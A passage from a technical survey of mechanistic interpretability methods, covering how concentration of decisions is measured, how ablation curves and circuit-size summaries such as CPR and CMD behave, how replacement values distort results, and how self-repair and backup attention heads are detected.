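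In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured this effect in a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, counting how many components it takes to reach 90% of the net contribution to the predicted token's logit. The median was 53 when each of an attention head's 64 output channels counted separately, and 24 when each head counted as one component. Counting whole heads also raised attention's share of the components from 27% to 45%.

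Averaging over prompts can also make a decision look more distributed than it is on any single prompt. Suppose a decision uses one unit on each of eight prompts, but a different unit each time. The entropy is 0 bits for every prompt. If the researcher averages the shares before computing the entropy, each unit gets one eighth and the entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight units. The average would be the same if all eight units contributed equally on every prompt, which would be a very different mechanism.

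The entropy of the averaged shares is never lower than the average entropy of each prompt's shares. The gap between them measures how much the location of the decision varies between prompts, so both are worth reporting. The gap is especially likely to be large for neurons, because the ones that matter vary so much between examples of the same task.

### Signs, noise and cancellation

Taking absolute values turns measurement error into apparent contributions. Suppose the eight-unit example also had 1,000 idle units, and errors gave half of them a score of +0.001 and the other half −0.001. Each error would be 0.1% of the true total. The errors would sum to zero, but their absolute values would sum to 1, which equals the total contribution of the original eight units.

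The effective number rises from 4.6 to 136, the participation ratio from 3.2 to 13, and the number of units needed for 80% from 3 to 608. Averaging the signed scores over 100 prompts before taking absolute values would shrink independent errors about tenfold and bring the effective number down to 10, while averaging after taking absolute values would not shrink the errors.

But averaging signed scores can erase real contributions. Suppose a unit has these effects at two token positions on two prompts:

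| | First position | Second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Prompt 2 | −3 | +1 | −2 |

Summing over positions and then averaging over prompts gives a score of 0. Taking the absolute value of each prompt's sum before averaging gives 2, and taking the absolute value at each position before summing gives 4. If a head pushes toward refusing harmful requests and toward answering harmless ones, its contributions could similarly cancel out in a signed average over both kinds.

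Researchers handle the order differently. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a language model that isn't a transformer, describes summing edge scores over positions and dimensions and then averaging over prompts. *AtP* defines a unit's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but estimates it by averaging absolute values, so that opposite effects on different prompts don't hide a unit. It also defines a cancellation ratio, where $I_j$ is the unit's effect on prompt pair $j$:

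$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_j I_j\right|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

The ratio is 0 when every effect has the same sign and 1 when the effects cancel completely. It is 1 for the unit in the table, using the sums for each prompt. Reporting the ratio alongside a concentration score would show how much the order of operations matters.

Cancellation can also happen within a single prompt. Suppose a unit adds 10 to the metric directly and causes later layers to subtract 9, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9, or 0.1, and the unit looks ten times less important than it is. Plain attribution patching is prone to this error. *AtP* proposes reducing it by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting scores.

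How much the treatment of signs matters in practice is clear from Oskin's 12-layer model, which has 46,080 components. The contributions pushing against the predicted token were about twenty times as large as the net contribution, so the number of components needed for 90% depended heavily on the total he chose:

| Total | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Net, with signs kept | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
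| Absolute values | 23,971 |

Oskin argues for using the net total because most of the canceling contributions come from moving and organizing information in the residual stream and have little to do with the particular prediction. His ablations offer some support. Removing the 16 components with the largest signed contributions lowered the predicted token's logit by 5.1 times the average change in other tokens' logits. The ratio was 2.9 when he ranked components by absolute value, since that ranking includes components that work against the prediction. Hanna and colleagues, however, use absolute values when selecting edges to avoid discarding units whose negative effects matter.

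The net count can also mislead, because it can be small even when many units contribute to a decision. Suppose 100 units each add 1 to a decision and 90 units each subtract 1, for a net of 10. Any nine of the positive units add up to 90% of the net, so removing them would nearly eliminate the decision, but they are no more important than the other 91 positive units. The net count therefore measures how few removals could undo a decision. The absolute count, here 171, is closer to the number of units involved.

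### Credit for late layers

Oskin's scores come from direct attribution, which gives little or no credit to a component that works by supplying information to later ones. This favors late layers because fewer components come after them to process their output.

To estimate the size of the bias, Oskin compared the two halves of his model. The later half received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Removing the later half's top 16 components changed 32% of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29%. The gap should have been considerably larger if the credit were accurate. The same comparison gave different results in some models that others had trained, so there is no fixed correction.

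An error like this distorts the measured location of a decision more than its measured concentration. If the two halves mattered equally, giving one twice as much credit as the other would lower the entropy across layers by only 0.08 bits. A researcher could get nearly the right concentration score and still conclude that the model decides later than it does. Attribution patching is less prone to this bias because its gradients include effects that pass through later layers.

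### Layer entropy in fine-tuned models

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) used normalized entropy to study whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) are also the ones the task depends on. They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

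One study measured how far each layer's attention patterns had moved from those of the original model after fine-tuning. It also scored every edge in the fine-tuned model with edge attribution patching (EAP), kept the top 400, and added up the scores in each layer. The normalized entropy of these sums ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 and was consistently lower than that of the attention changes, so causal importance was more concentrated than attention change. The two were also largely uncorrelated across layers, which makes the layers whose attention changes most a poor guide to where the resulting behavior is computed.

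Li and colleagues checked the selected edges by patching them, which lowered task performance by 79% to 86%. Patching 400 random edges lowered it by 44% to 67%. The selected edges matter more, but the damage from patching random edges is surprisingly large if the task depends on a small part of the network.

The comparison of entropies is also uneven, because Li and colleagues computed the importance scores from only the top 400 edges but the attention changes from every head. Dropping small scores lowers entropy. In the eight-unit example, keeping only the top three units and setting the rest to zero reduces the normalized entropy from 0.74 to 0.43, a drop about as large as the whole range they report. This step may explain some of the difference in entropy between importance and attention change. The two may also correlate weakly partly because the edge scores include MLP blocks and the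 attention measure doesn't.

Adding up edge scores can also count the same effect more than once. If information flows from one unit to a second and then to the output, both edges can receive full credit for the same effect, so the sums for different layers aren't separate shares of one total. Even if we ignore these problems, the entropies indicate moderate concentration. In a 16-layer model such as Llama-3.2-1B, values of 0.40 and 0.74 correspond to about three and eight equally important layers.

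## Drawing ablation curves and measuring circuit size

Attribution scores are mostly estimates, and adding them up assumes that units contribute independently. An ablation curve avoids both problems. The researcher ablates larger and larger groups of units, measures the decision metric each time, and finds how many units it takes to break or reproduce the behavior. People usually call this number the size of the circuit. It depends on how the researcher ranks the units, what value replaces an ablated activation, and how much of the behavior the circuit has to reproduce.

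### From a ranking to two curves

The researcher ranks the units from most to least important, usually by attribution score. On a fresh set of prompts, the researcher then ablates the top unit, the top two, the top four and so on. This removal curve tests necessity, and a steep early drop means that losing a few units breaks the behavior. A second curve tests sufficiency by keeping only the top units and ablating everything else. For matched controls, the researcher repeats both curves with random units. The researcher tests specificity separately, on other behaviors.

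Write $m(C)$ for the average decision metric when only the units in $C$ are intact, $m(N)$ for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated. The two curves then plot

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad c(C) = \frac{m(N \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

against the size of $C$. The first quantity is faithfulness. Arora and colleagues call the second completeness, a confusing name because lower is better. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

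Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ matters because a model with everything ablated can still favor one decision. Suppose the log-odds of refusing are 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit. If the empty circuit's log-odds are −1, faithfulness is (3 − (−1))/(4 − (−1)) = 0.8. If they are 2, faithfulness is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 0.5.

Controls can greatly change how we read a curve. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behavior depends on fewer connections. On indirect object identification (the task about Mary, John and the drink), median accuracy was 0.52 after cutting the circuit's connections and 0.98 after cutting the same number of random connections. The damage therefore depended on which connections were cut, not how many.

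Comparing an ablation with ablations of random units doesn't control for the size and location of the change it makes to the residual stream, and that change may do damage regardless of what information was lost. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers by adding the same change to the stream with its coordinates shuffled. In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention with another kind of layer, the accuracy lost to real and shuffled changes differed by less than 0.05 percentage points on average. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the control can detect lost information. However, ablating MambaVision's blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, which left little room for a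 difference.

The same study shows why drawing the curve requires removing units together. Ablating all the MambaVision blocks of one type at once reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the reductions from ablating each block alone.

The removal and keep-only curves can also point to different units as important. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, compared a circuit of attention heads with a group of heads whose scores were near zero. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, keeping only the near-zero heads preserved accuracy better than keeping only the circuit for several languages. But removing the near-zero heads did much less harm than removing the circuit, so a researcher who drew only the keep-only curve would have picked the wrong group. According to the paper, the near-zero heads may be redundant, or keeping only them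 may remove other heads that interfere with the task.

### The benchmark's two areas

A curve is hard to compare across dozens of methods, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reduce it to two areas. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's edges, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

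The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. A method scores well on CPR by finding units that help the model give the right answer. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A method scores well on CMD by reproducing what the model does, including the effects of units that make the right answer less likely.

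The distinction matters because faithfulness can exceed 1. Suppose it is 1.5 for half the circuit sizes and 0.5 for the other half. CPR is then 1, as it would be if every circuit matched the full model, while CMD is 0.5. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports a CPR of 3.20 for EAP-IG on indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, so on average its circuits favored the correct name about three times as strongly as the full model did. The reported CMD for the same method and task is 0.04. A single curve cannot have both scores, because CPR cannot differ from 1 by more than the CMD. The two scores must come from different selections of edges, probably because ranking by signed score leaves out edges that work against the answer and ranking by absolute value keeps them.

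The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges) and joins the points with straight lines. In GPT-2 small, the smallest circuit has about 32 edges.

To compare circuits made of different units, the benchmark converts them all to a weighted edge count:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of coordinates in the output of unit $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of coordinates that the circuit keeps. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges. Including the whole head adds 100 edges to the circuit's size, including a quarter of its output coordinates adds 25, and including only three of its edges adds three. This way of counting puts circuits made of whole components at a disadvantage. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the version of integrated gradients that selects components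 had a CMD of 0.27, compared with 0.03 for a version that selects edges.

An edge count is a fair measure of circuit size only if the test ablates every edge outside the circuit. Many studies select particular edges but then keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. When a study reports a small edge count with such a test, the circuit that produced the behavior was much larger than the count implies.

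### Two models and three summaries

Suppose we measure the same decision in two models and get these faithfulness scores, with a score of 0 for the empty circuit:

| Share of edges kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The decision is clearly more localized in model A. How much more depends on the summary:

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
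|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (CPR) | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Distance from the full model (CMD) | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Share of edges needed for 80% | 7% | 50% |
| Average height on a logarithmic axis from 1% to 100% | 0.86 | 0.42 |

The models' areas differ by a factor of 1.4, while the circuit sizes needed for 80% differ by a factor of seven. The area reflects little of how small circuits perform, because circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges can contribute at most 0.1 to it when faithfulness stays between 0 and 1. A model whose circuits reproduced nothing below 10% of the edges and everything above it would have no small circuit, but its area would be 0.9, almost as high as model A's.

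The benchmark's own scores have this property. Seven of its ten circuit sizes are at or below 10% of the edges, and together they cover only a tenth of the axis. The range from 50% to 100% covers half the axis, and its contribution to the score depends only on the 50% circuit, because the full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition. If a method's circuits had zero faithfulness at every size up to 50%, its CMD would be about 0.75. Mueller and colleagues' random control scored between 0.68 and 0.75, so a CMD of 0.3 would be better than chance but wouldn't imply a small circuit.

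The size at a single threshold leaves out the rest of the curve, and the gap between two models can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. At a threshold of 50%, model A needs about 0.8% of its edges and model B needs 26%, a ratio of about 31. At 95%, they need 30% and 87.5%, and the ratio falls to about three. The 7% in the table is also partly an artifact of joining the points with a straight line. We measured only that model A crosses 80% somewhere between 1% and 10% of its edges, and a straight line on a logarithmic axis would cross it at 4.6%.

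A logarithmic axis gives the step from 1% to 10% as much width as the step from 10% to 100%, so differences between small circuits affect the average much more than on a linear axis. This suits a question about localization, but a logarithmic axis has no zero, so the average depends on where the axis starts. If we start it at 0.1% and estimate faithfulness there by interpolating linearly from zero, the averages for the same models drop from 0.86 and 0.42 to 0.68 and 0.29. It makes sense to publish the whole curve, with circuit sizes at two or three thresholds, and to state the axis and its starting point with any area under the curve.

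### Choosing what replaces an activation

Every point on the curve also depends on whether the researcher replaces activations with zero, with an average (mean ablation) or with values from another prompt (resample ablation), which can be random or paired with the original. Consider two components that add directly to the log-odds of refusing:

| Replacement value | Drop for a component that adds 5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones | Drop for a component that adds 10 on every prompt |
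|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 10 |
| Mean over harmful prompts | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over an equal mix of both | 2.5 | 0 |
| Value from a harmless prompt | 5 | 0 |

The drops are for a harmful prompt. Zero ablation makes the second component look twice as important as the first, although the second component doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Taking the mean over harmful prompts alone makes the first component look irrelevant, because that mean contains the signal the researcher wants to remove. This mistake is easy to make in a study of refusal, where the natural test set consists of prompts the model refuses.

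In real networks, an unnatural replacement value also does damage of its own, and Li and Subramani see no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, and it is the only part that measures what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or put the network in an incoherent state.

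To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant $a^*$ that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x; a)$ is the model's output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from the normal output. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement's average damage is an average over constants, and none of these constants does better than $a^*$. Any extra damage from zero, mean or random resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

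Li and Janson measured how much more damage other ablation methods do than the optimal constant, for attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as random resampling. Zero ablation therefore overstated the typical component's importance about ninefold. Resampling does more damage than mean ablation partly because a random draw is, on average, twice as far from the original value in squared distance as the mean is.

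This inflation also affects circuit size. When a circuit leaves out most of the network, thousands of unnatural values interfere with the remaining units, and the circuit needs more units to compensate. With 1,000 edges, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 62% less error than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under random resampling. The ablation method can therefore account for much of a behavior's apparent spread.

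However, optimal ablation requires training a constant for each component, and a constant tuned on refused prompts could preserve the tendency to refuse, as the mean does. If good pairs exist, values from paired prompts take less compute, and in Li and Janson's test they came close to optimal ablation for single components.

The correct circuit may also depend on the question being asked. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Under zero ablation the edge is essential, because the program depends on the positions. Under resample ablation it is unnecessary, because every prompt supplies the same positions. Both circuits are correct, but for different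 tasks. Similarly, a circuit found by zero ablation in a chat model would include the machinery that makes it answer in sentences, while resample ablation with a paired harmless prompt would leave most of that machinery out.

Miller and colleagues also retested the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, which its discoverers had reported recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. The result ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they ablated components or edges, used means or resampled values, and distinguished between token positions. Even with a single method, results for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so a curve of averages should include a measure of spread.

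Newer circuits are no more robust. *Circuit Condensation* built its circuits using values from altered prompts. Under mean ablation instead, a 64-edge circuit for completing Python documentation in Gemma 3 1B scored 0.00, as did a 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 3B. A 512-edge circuit in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The two circuits that scored 0.00 may be real circuits for the difference between the original and altered prompts, but they cannot do the task alone.

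### What a small circuit proves

A small circuit with high faithfulness proves that a small set of units is enough to reproduce the metric on the tested prompts with the chosen replacement values. The circuit's size is an upper limit on the number of units needed, because search methods can miss smaller circuits. In *Circuit Condensation*, seven of the circuits for indirect object identification were small enough for every subset to be tested, and five of those seven contained a smaller subset that was also faithful. It is harder to determine whether the circuit is the mechanism the model normally uses.

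A study from October 2026 casts doubt on using faithfulness even to choose between two circuits of the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, always using resample ablation. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on this second test. (One task, which asks for a year later than a given one, counted any later year as correct.)

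They began with published circuits for four tasks and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with others, keeping each circuit's size constant. With resample ablation in both tests, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits. When they computed faithfulness with zero ablation, the rate on the task about years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, which is about what random choice would give. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with higher faithfulness was right 25.5 percentage points less often than the other. For circuits found by four automated search methods, the misranking rate with resample ablation was 13.2% to 24.4%.

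Those last figures sound worse than they are. Following the wrong ranking lost only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, and two similarity measures can be expected to rank nearly tied circuits differently. The second test also ablates everything outside the circuit, so it favors the circuit that works better in isolation, which may not be the one closer to the model's mechanism. The zero-ablation results are harder to dismiss.

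Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to the replaced signals, which change the inputs to the units that remain. They took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, some restoration reversed the ranking, and the reversal held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections they had defined was enough. But the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so some might have reversed the ranking by luck. The experiment shows that the surrounding signals can change which circuit looks better, but not that more natural signals reliably make the better one rank higher.

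A circuit can also be faithful on one phrasing of a task and fail on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (May 2026), Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They extracted a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, keeping 5% of the edges, and tested it on the other variants. This gave 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did.

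Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some of these failures may be mild, but others are severe. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit extracted from questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If refusal behaves like this, a circuit extracted from one style of harmful request could miss much of what happens on another.

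Mixing the phrasings does not solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from an equal mix of addition and box questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on box questions. But the circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on box questions, and the circuit extracted from box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness on a varied dataset because it combines two mechanisms.

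But circuits with different edges don't always indicate different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models (open models built for research) on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, but when they tested each circuit on the other kinds of token, they found no reliable sign of specialization. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on equally common tokens also returned different edges.

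These two studies are compatible because both rely on testing a circuit on new prompts. Edge overlap is a poor substitute for that test. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) and pairs that transferred in only one (0.55).

Comparing circuit sizes is safer when the extraction procedure stays the same. When Sheng and Fu repeatedly extracted a compact circuit from their models of formal proofs, the training conditions ranked in the same order by circuit size each time. Two broader kinds of circuit also kept their order whether each attention head counted as one node or had separate nodes for its query and key. Even then, the ranking can depend on how faithful the circuit has to be.

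Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, shows this in a test from September 2026. He trained copies of GPT-2 small on the same billion tokens, one normally and others adversarially, which means that training also included inputs shifted slightly to make prediction harder. The main adversarially trained copy had simpler representations. On indirect object identification, 1,196 sparse autoencoder features were active at the relevant tokens, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the normal copy. Both copies solved more than 99% of the problems. One might expect the copy with simpler representations to have the smaller circuit too, but the answer depended on the threshold:

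| Faithfulness required | Edges, normal training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Each count is the first size on a coarse grid to reach the threshold, so small differences may appear as ties. The large gap at 95% also appeared in the three other adversarially trained copies that passed Elimadi's checks, and in a pair trained on different text. This result covers only one small model and one task.

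The area under the curve was larger for the normally trained copy, at 0.87 versus 0.60. Elimadi plots the curve on a logarithmic axis, where the range in which the normal copy leads, from about 64 to 512 edges, looks wide. On a linear axis, that range would take up 1.4% of the width, and the range from 2,000 to 16,000 edges, where the adversarially trained copy leads, would take up 43%. The area would then probably be larger for the adversarially trained copy, so the choice of axis alone could determine which model's behavior appears more localized.

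## Finding backups that single ablations miss

An ablation curve is only as reliable as the ranking used to produce it. A ranking that scores units one at a time can miss units that substitute for one another, like the earlier pair joined by OR. In real models, ablating some units often changes what the remaining ones do, so the output changes less than the lost contribution would suggest, an effect researchers call self-repair.

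### Name movers and their backups

The best-studied case is indirect object identification (the task about Mary, John and the drink) in GPT-2 small, with the difference between the two names' logits as the decision metric. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the behavior to several groups of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while negative name movers lower that name's logit. Backup name movers do little in the intact model but copy the name when the main name movers are ablated.

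*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups work. The intact margin is 2.57, and the three main name movers directly add 2.52 to it. Removing them lowers the margin by only 0.28, although it would eliminate nearly the whole margin if nothing else changed.

| Heads removed | Sum of individual effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three main name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
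| Eight documented backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each of the eleven heads looks minor when ablated alone, reducing the margin by about 2% on average. Ablating all eleven together reduces it by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects, whereas ablating a random set of the same size has roughly the summed effect. About half the margin remains after all eleven are ablated, so they aren't the whole mechanism.

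Heads other than the backups also compensate. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to two negative heads. These heads lower the logit of a name they attend to, and they attend less to the correct name when the name movers are removed.

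### Self-repair in other models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model completing facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks also subtracted less from the answer. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables units during training and would be an obvious reason for a model to develop backups.

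Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the search to ordinary text and single heads. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that the output doesn't lose when the head is ablated. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

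Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of self-repair. One is layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by its size before the model computes logits. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies whatever remains. As a rough guide, this offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. The other cause is a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is ablated. These neurons differed between prompts. When the researchers ablated one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

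### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues introduced a method for finding units that become important only after others fail. It starts from a primary set $S$ of units the researcher already knows are important, such as the three name movers.

1. With $S$ in place, ablate each candidate unit $u$ alone and record the change in the output logits, $\delta_u$.
2. Remove all of $S$ and record the logits as a new baseline.
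3. With $S$ still removed, ablate each candidate again and record the further change, $\delta_{u|S}$.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown:

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Changes to improbable tokens therefore contribute little to $\mathcal{E}$, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect it. An irrelevant unit has no effect in either state, and a unit with the same effect in both has zero growth.

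The case for removing $S$ rests on a small constructed example. Suppose $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, $b$ is the activation of a backup, and the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,w$$

where $w$ is the change in the logits that favors the right answer. A third unit is active but has no influence on $z$. In the intact model $q = 1$, so $b$ drops out of the equation. Ablating the backup does nothing, and its gradient is zero, exactly as for the irrelevant unit. If both units have an activation of 1, no score based on a unit's own activation, gradient or ablation effect in the intact model can tell them apart. Once $q = 0$, the backup supplies all of $w$ and the irrelevant unit still supplies nothing.

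A second result explains what the growth in effect consists of. The interaction between two units is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{\{u,s\}} = \delta_{\{u,s\}} - \delta_u - \delta_s$$

For two units joined by OR, the separate effects are zero and the interaction is the entire decision. Larger groups have interactions of their own, defined as whatever the smaller groups leave unexplained. Gong and colleagues prove that

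$$\delta_{u|S} = \delta_u + \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

With three name movers, the sum has seven terms for each candidate: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Conditional ablation measures their total without computing any of them separately, so it can miss interactions that cancel out.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small outside the primary set. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

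| Score | State of the model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in that gradient-based score | Both compared | 0.938 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Both compared | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states, since a gradient-based score does almost as well when it is also compared across them. The result also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers did. Removing these matched sets instead of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40.

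To check that the top eight heads were compensating, they removed the name movers while holding those eight heads' outputs at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held random heads instead. However, only four of the top eight were documented backups, and the top 20 included only six. Some of the other heads may be backups that earlier researchers missed.

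Real backups are also easier to find than the constructed example suggests, because they aren't completely dormant. A ranking of heads by how closely their output size tracked the name movers' output size scored 0.93 without any ablation. The proof doesn't cover this kind of score because the score compares units with one another.

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 12 tests across four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, growth correlated positively with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tried the method in eight other models, using the task of continuing a repeated sequence. In every model, removing the heads it selected, along with the main heads for the task, did more damage than removing random ones. The damage averaged 6.7 times that of random heads, but removing heads selected by a gradient-based score from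 the intact model did slightly more, at 6.9 times. These models have no documented backups to check against, so it is unclear how well the method finds backups outside GPT-2 small.

### The dose account

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu proposed a rival account in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is that the units that compensate already oppose the removed signal in the intact model, and ablation only releases that opposition.

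Ahmad and colleagues asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the decision by the logit margin in favor of the correct verdict. They found that one neuron mattered most in Llama, and two in each of the other models. Replacing these core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 52.7% to 56.6%.

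The core neurons carry roughly a quarter of the difference between a true statement and a false one, which is a lot for one or two neurons. Their share is not more than half, because swapping every activation would reverse the verdict, which is a drop of about 200% rather than 100%.

To see how other units respond, Ahmad and colleagues changed the core's activation gradually. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the original statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ their average. The dose $\lambda$ sets the activation to

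$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

A dose of 1 is the intact model, 0 is the neutral midpoint and −1 is the full swap. Any ablation corresponds to some dose, but the researcher usually doesn't choose it. If a neuron's activation is 6 in the intact model and 2 after the full swap, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, well past the full swap. If the two values are 5 and 3, the same ablation gives a dose of −4.

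At each dose, they measured how much a downstream unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = o_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept $o_r$ is the contribution at the neutral dose, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is the response to the core. A unit is called a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if it is positive. For example, the fitted line for one Gemma neuron has an intercept of −0.195 and a slope of −0.653. The neuron lowers the margin by 0.85 in the intact model and by 0.20 at the neutral dose, and raises it by 0.46 after a full swap.

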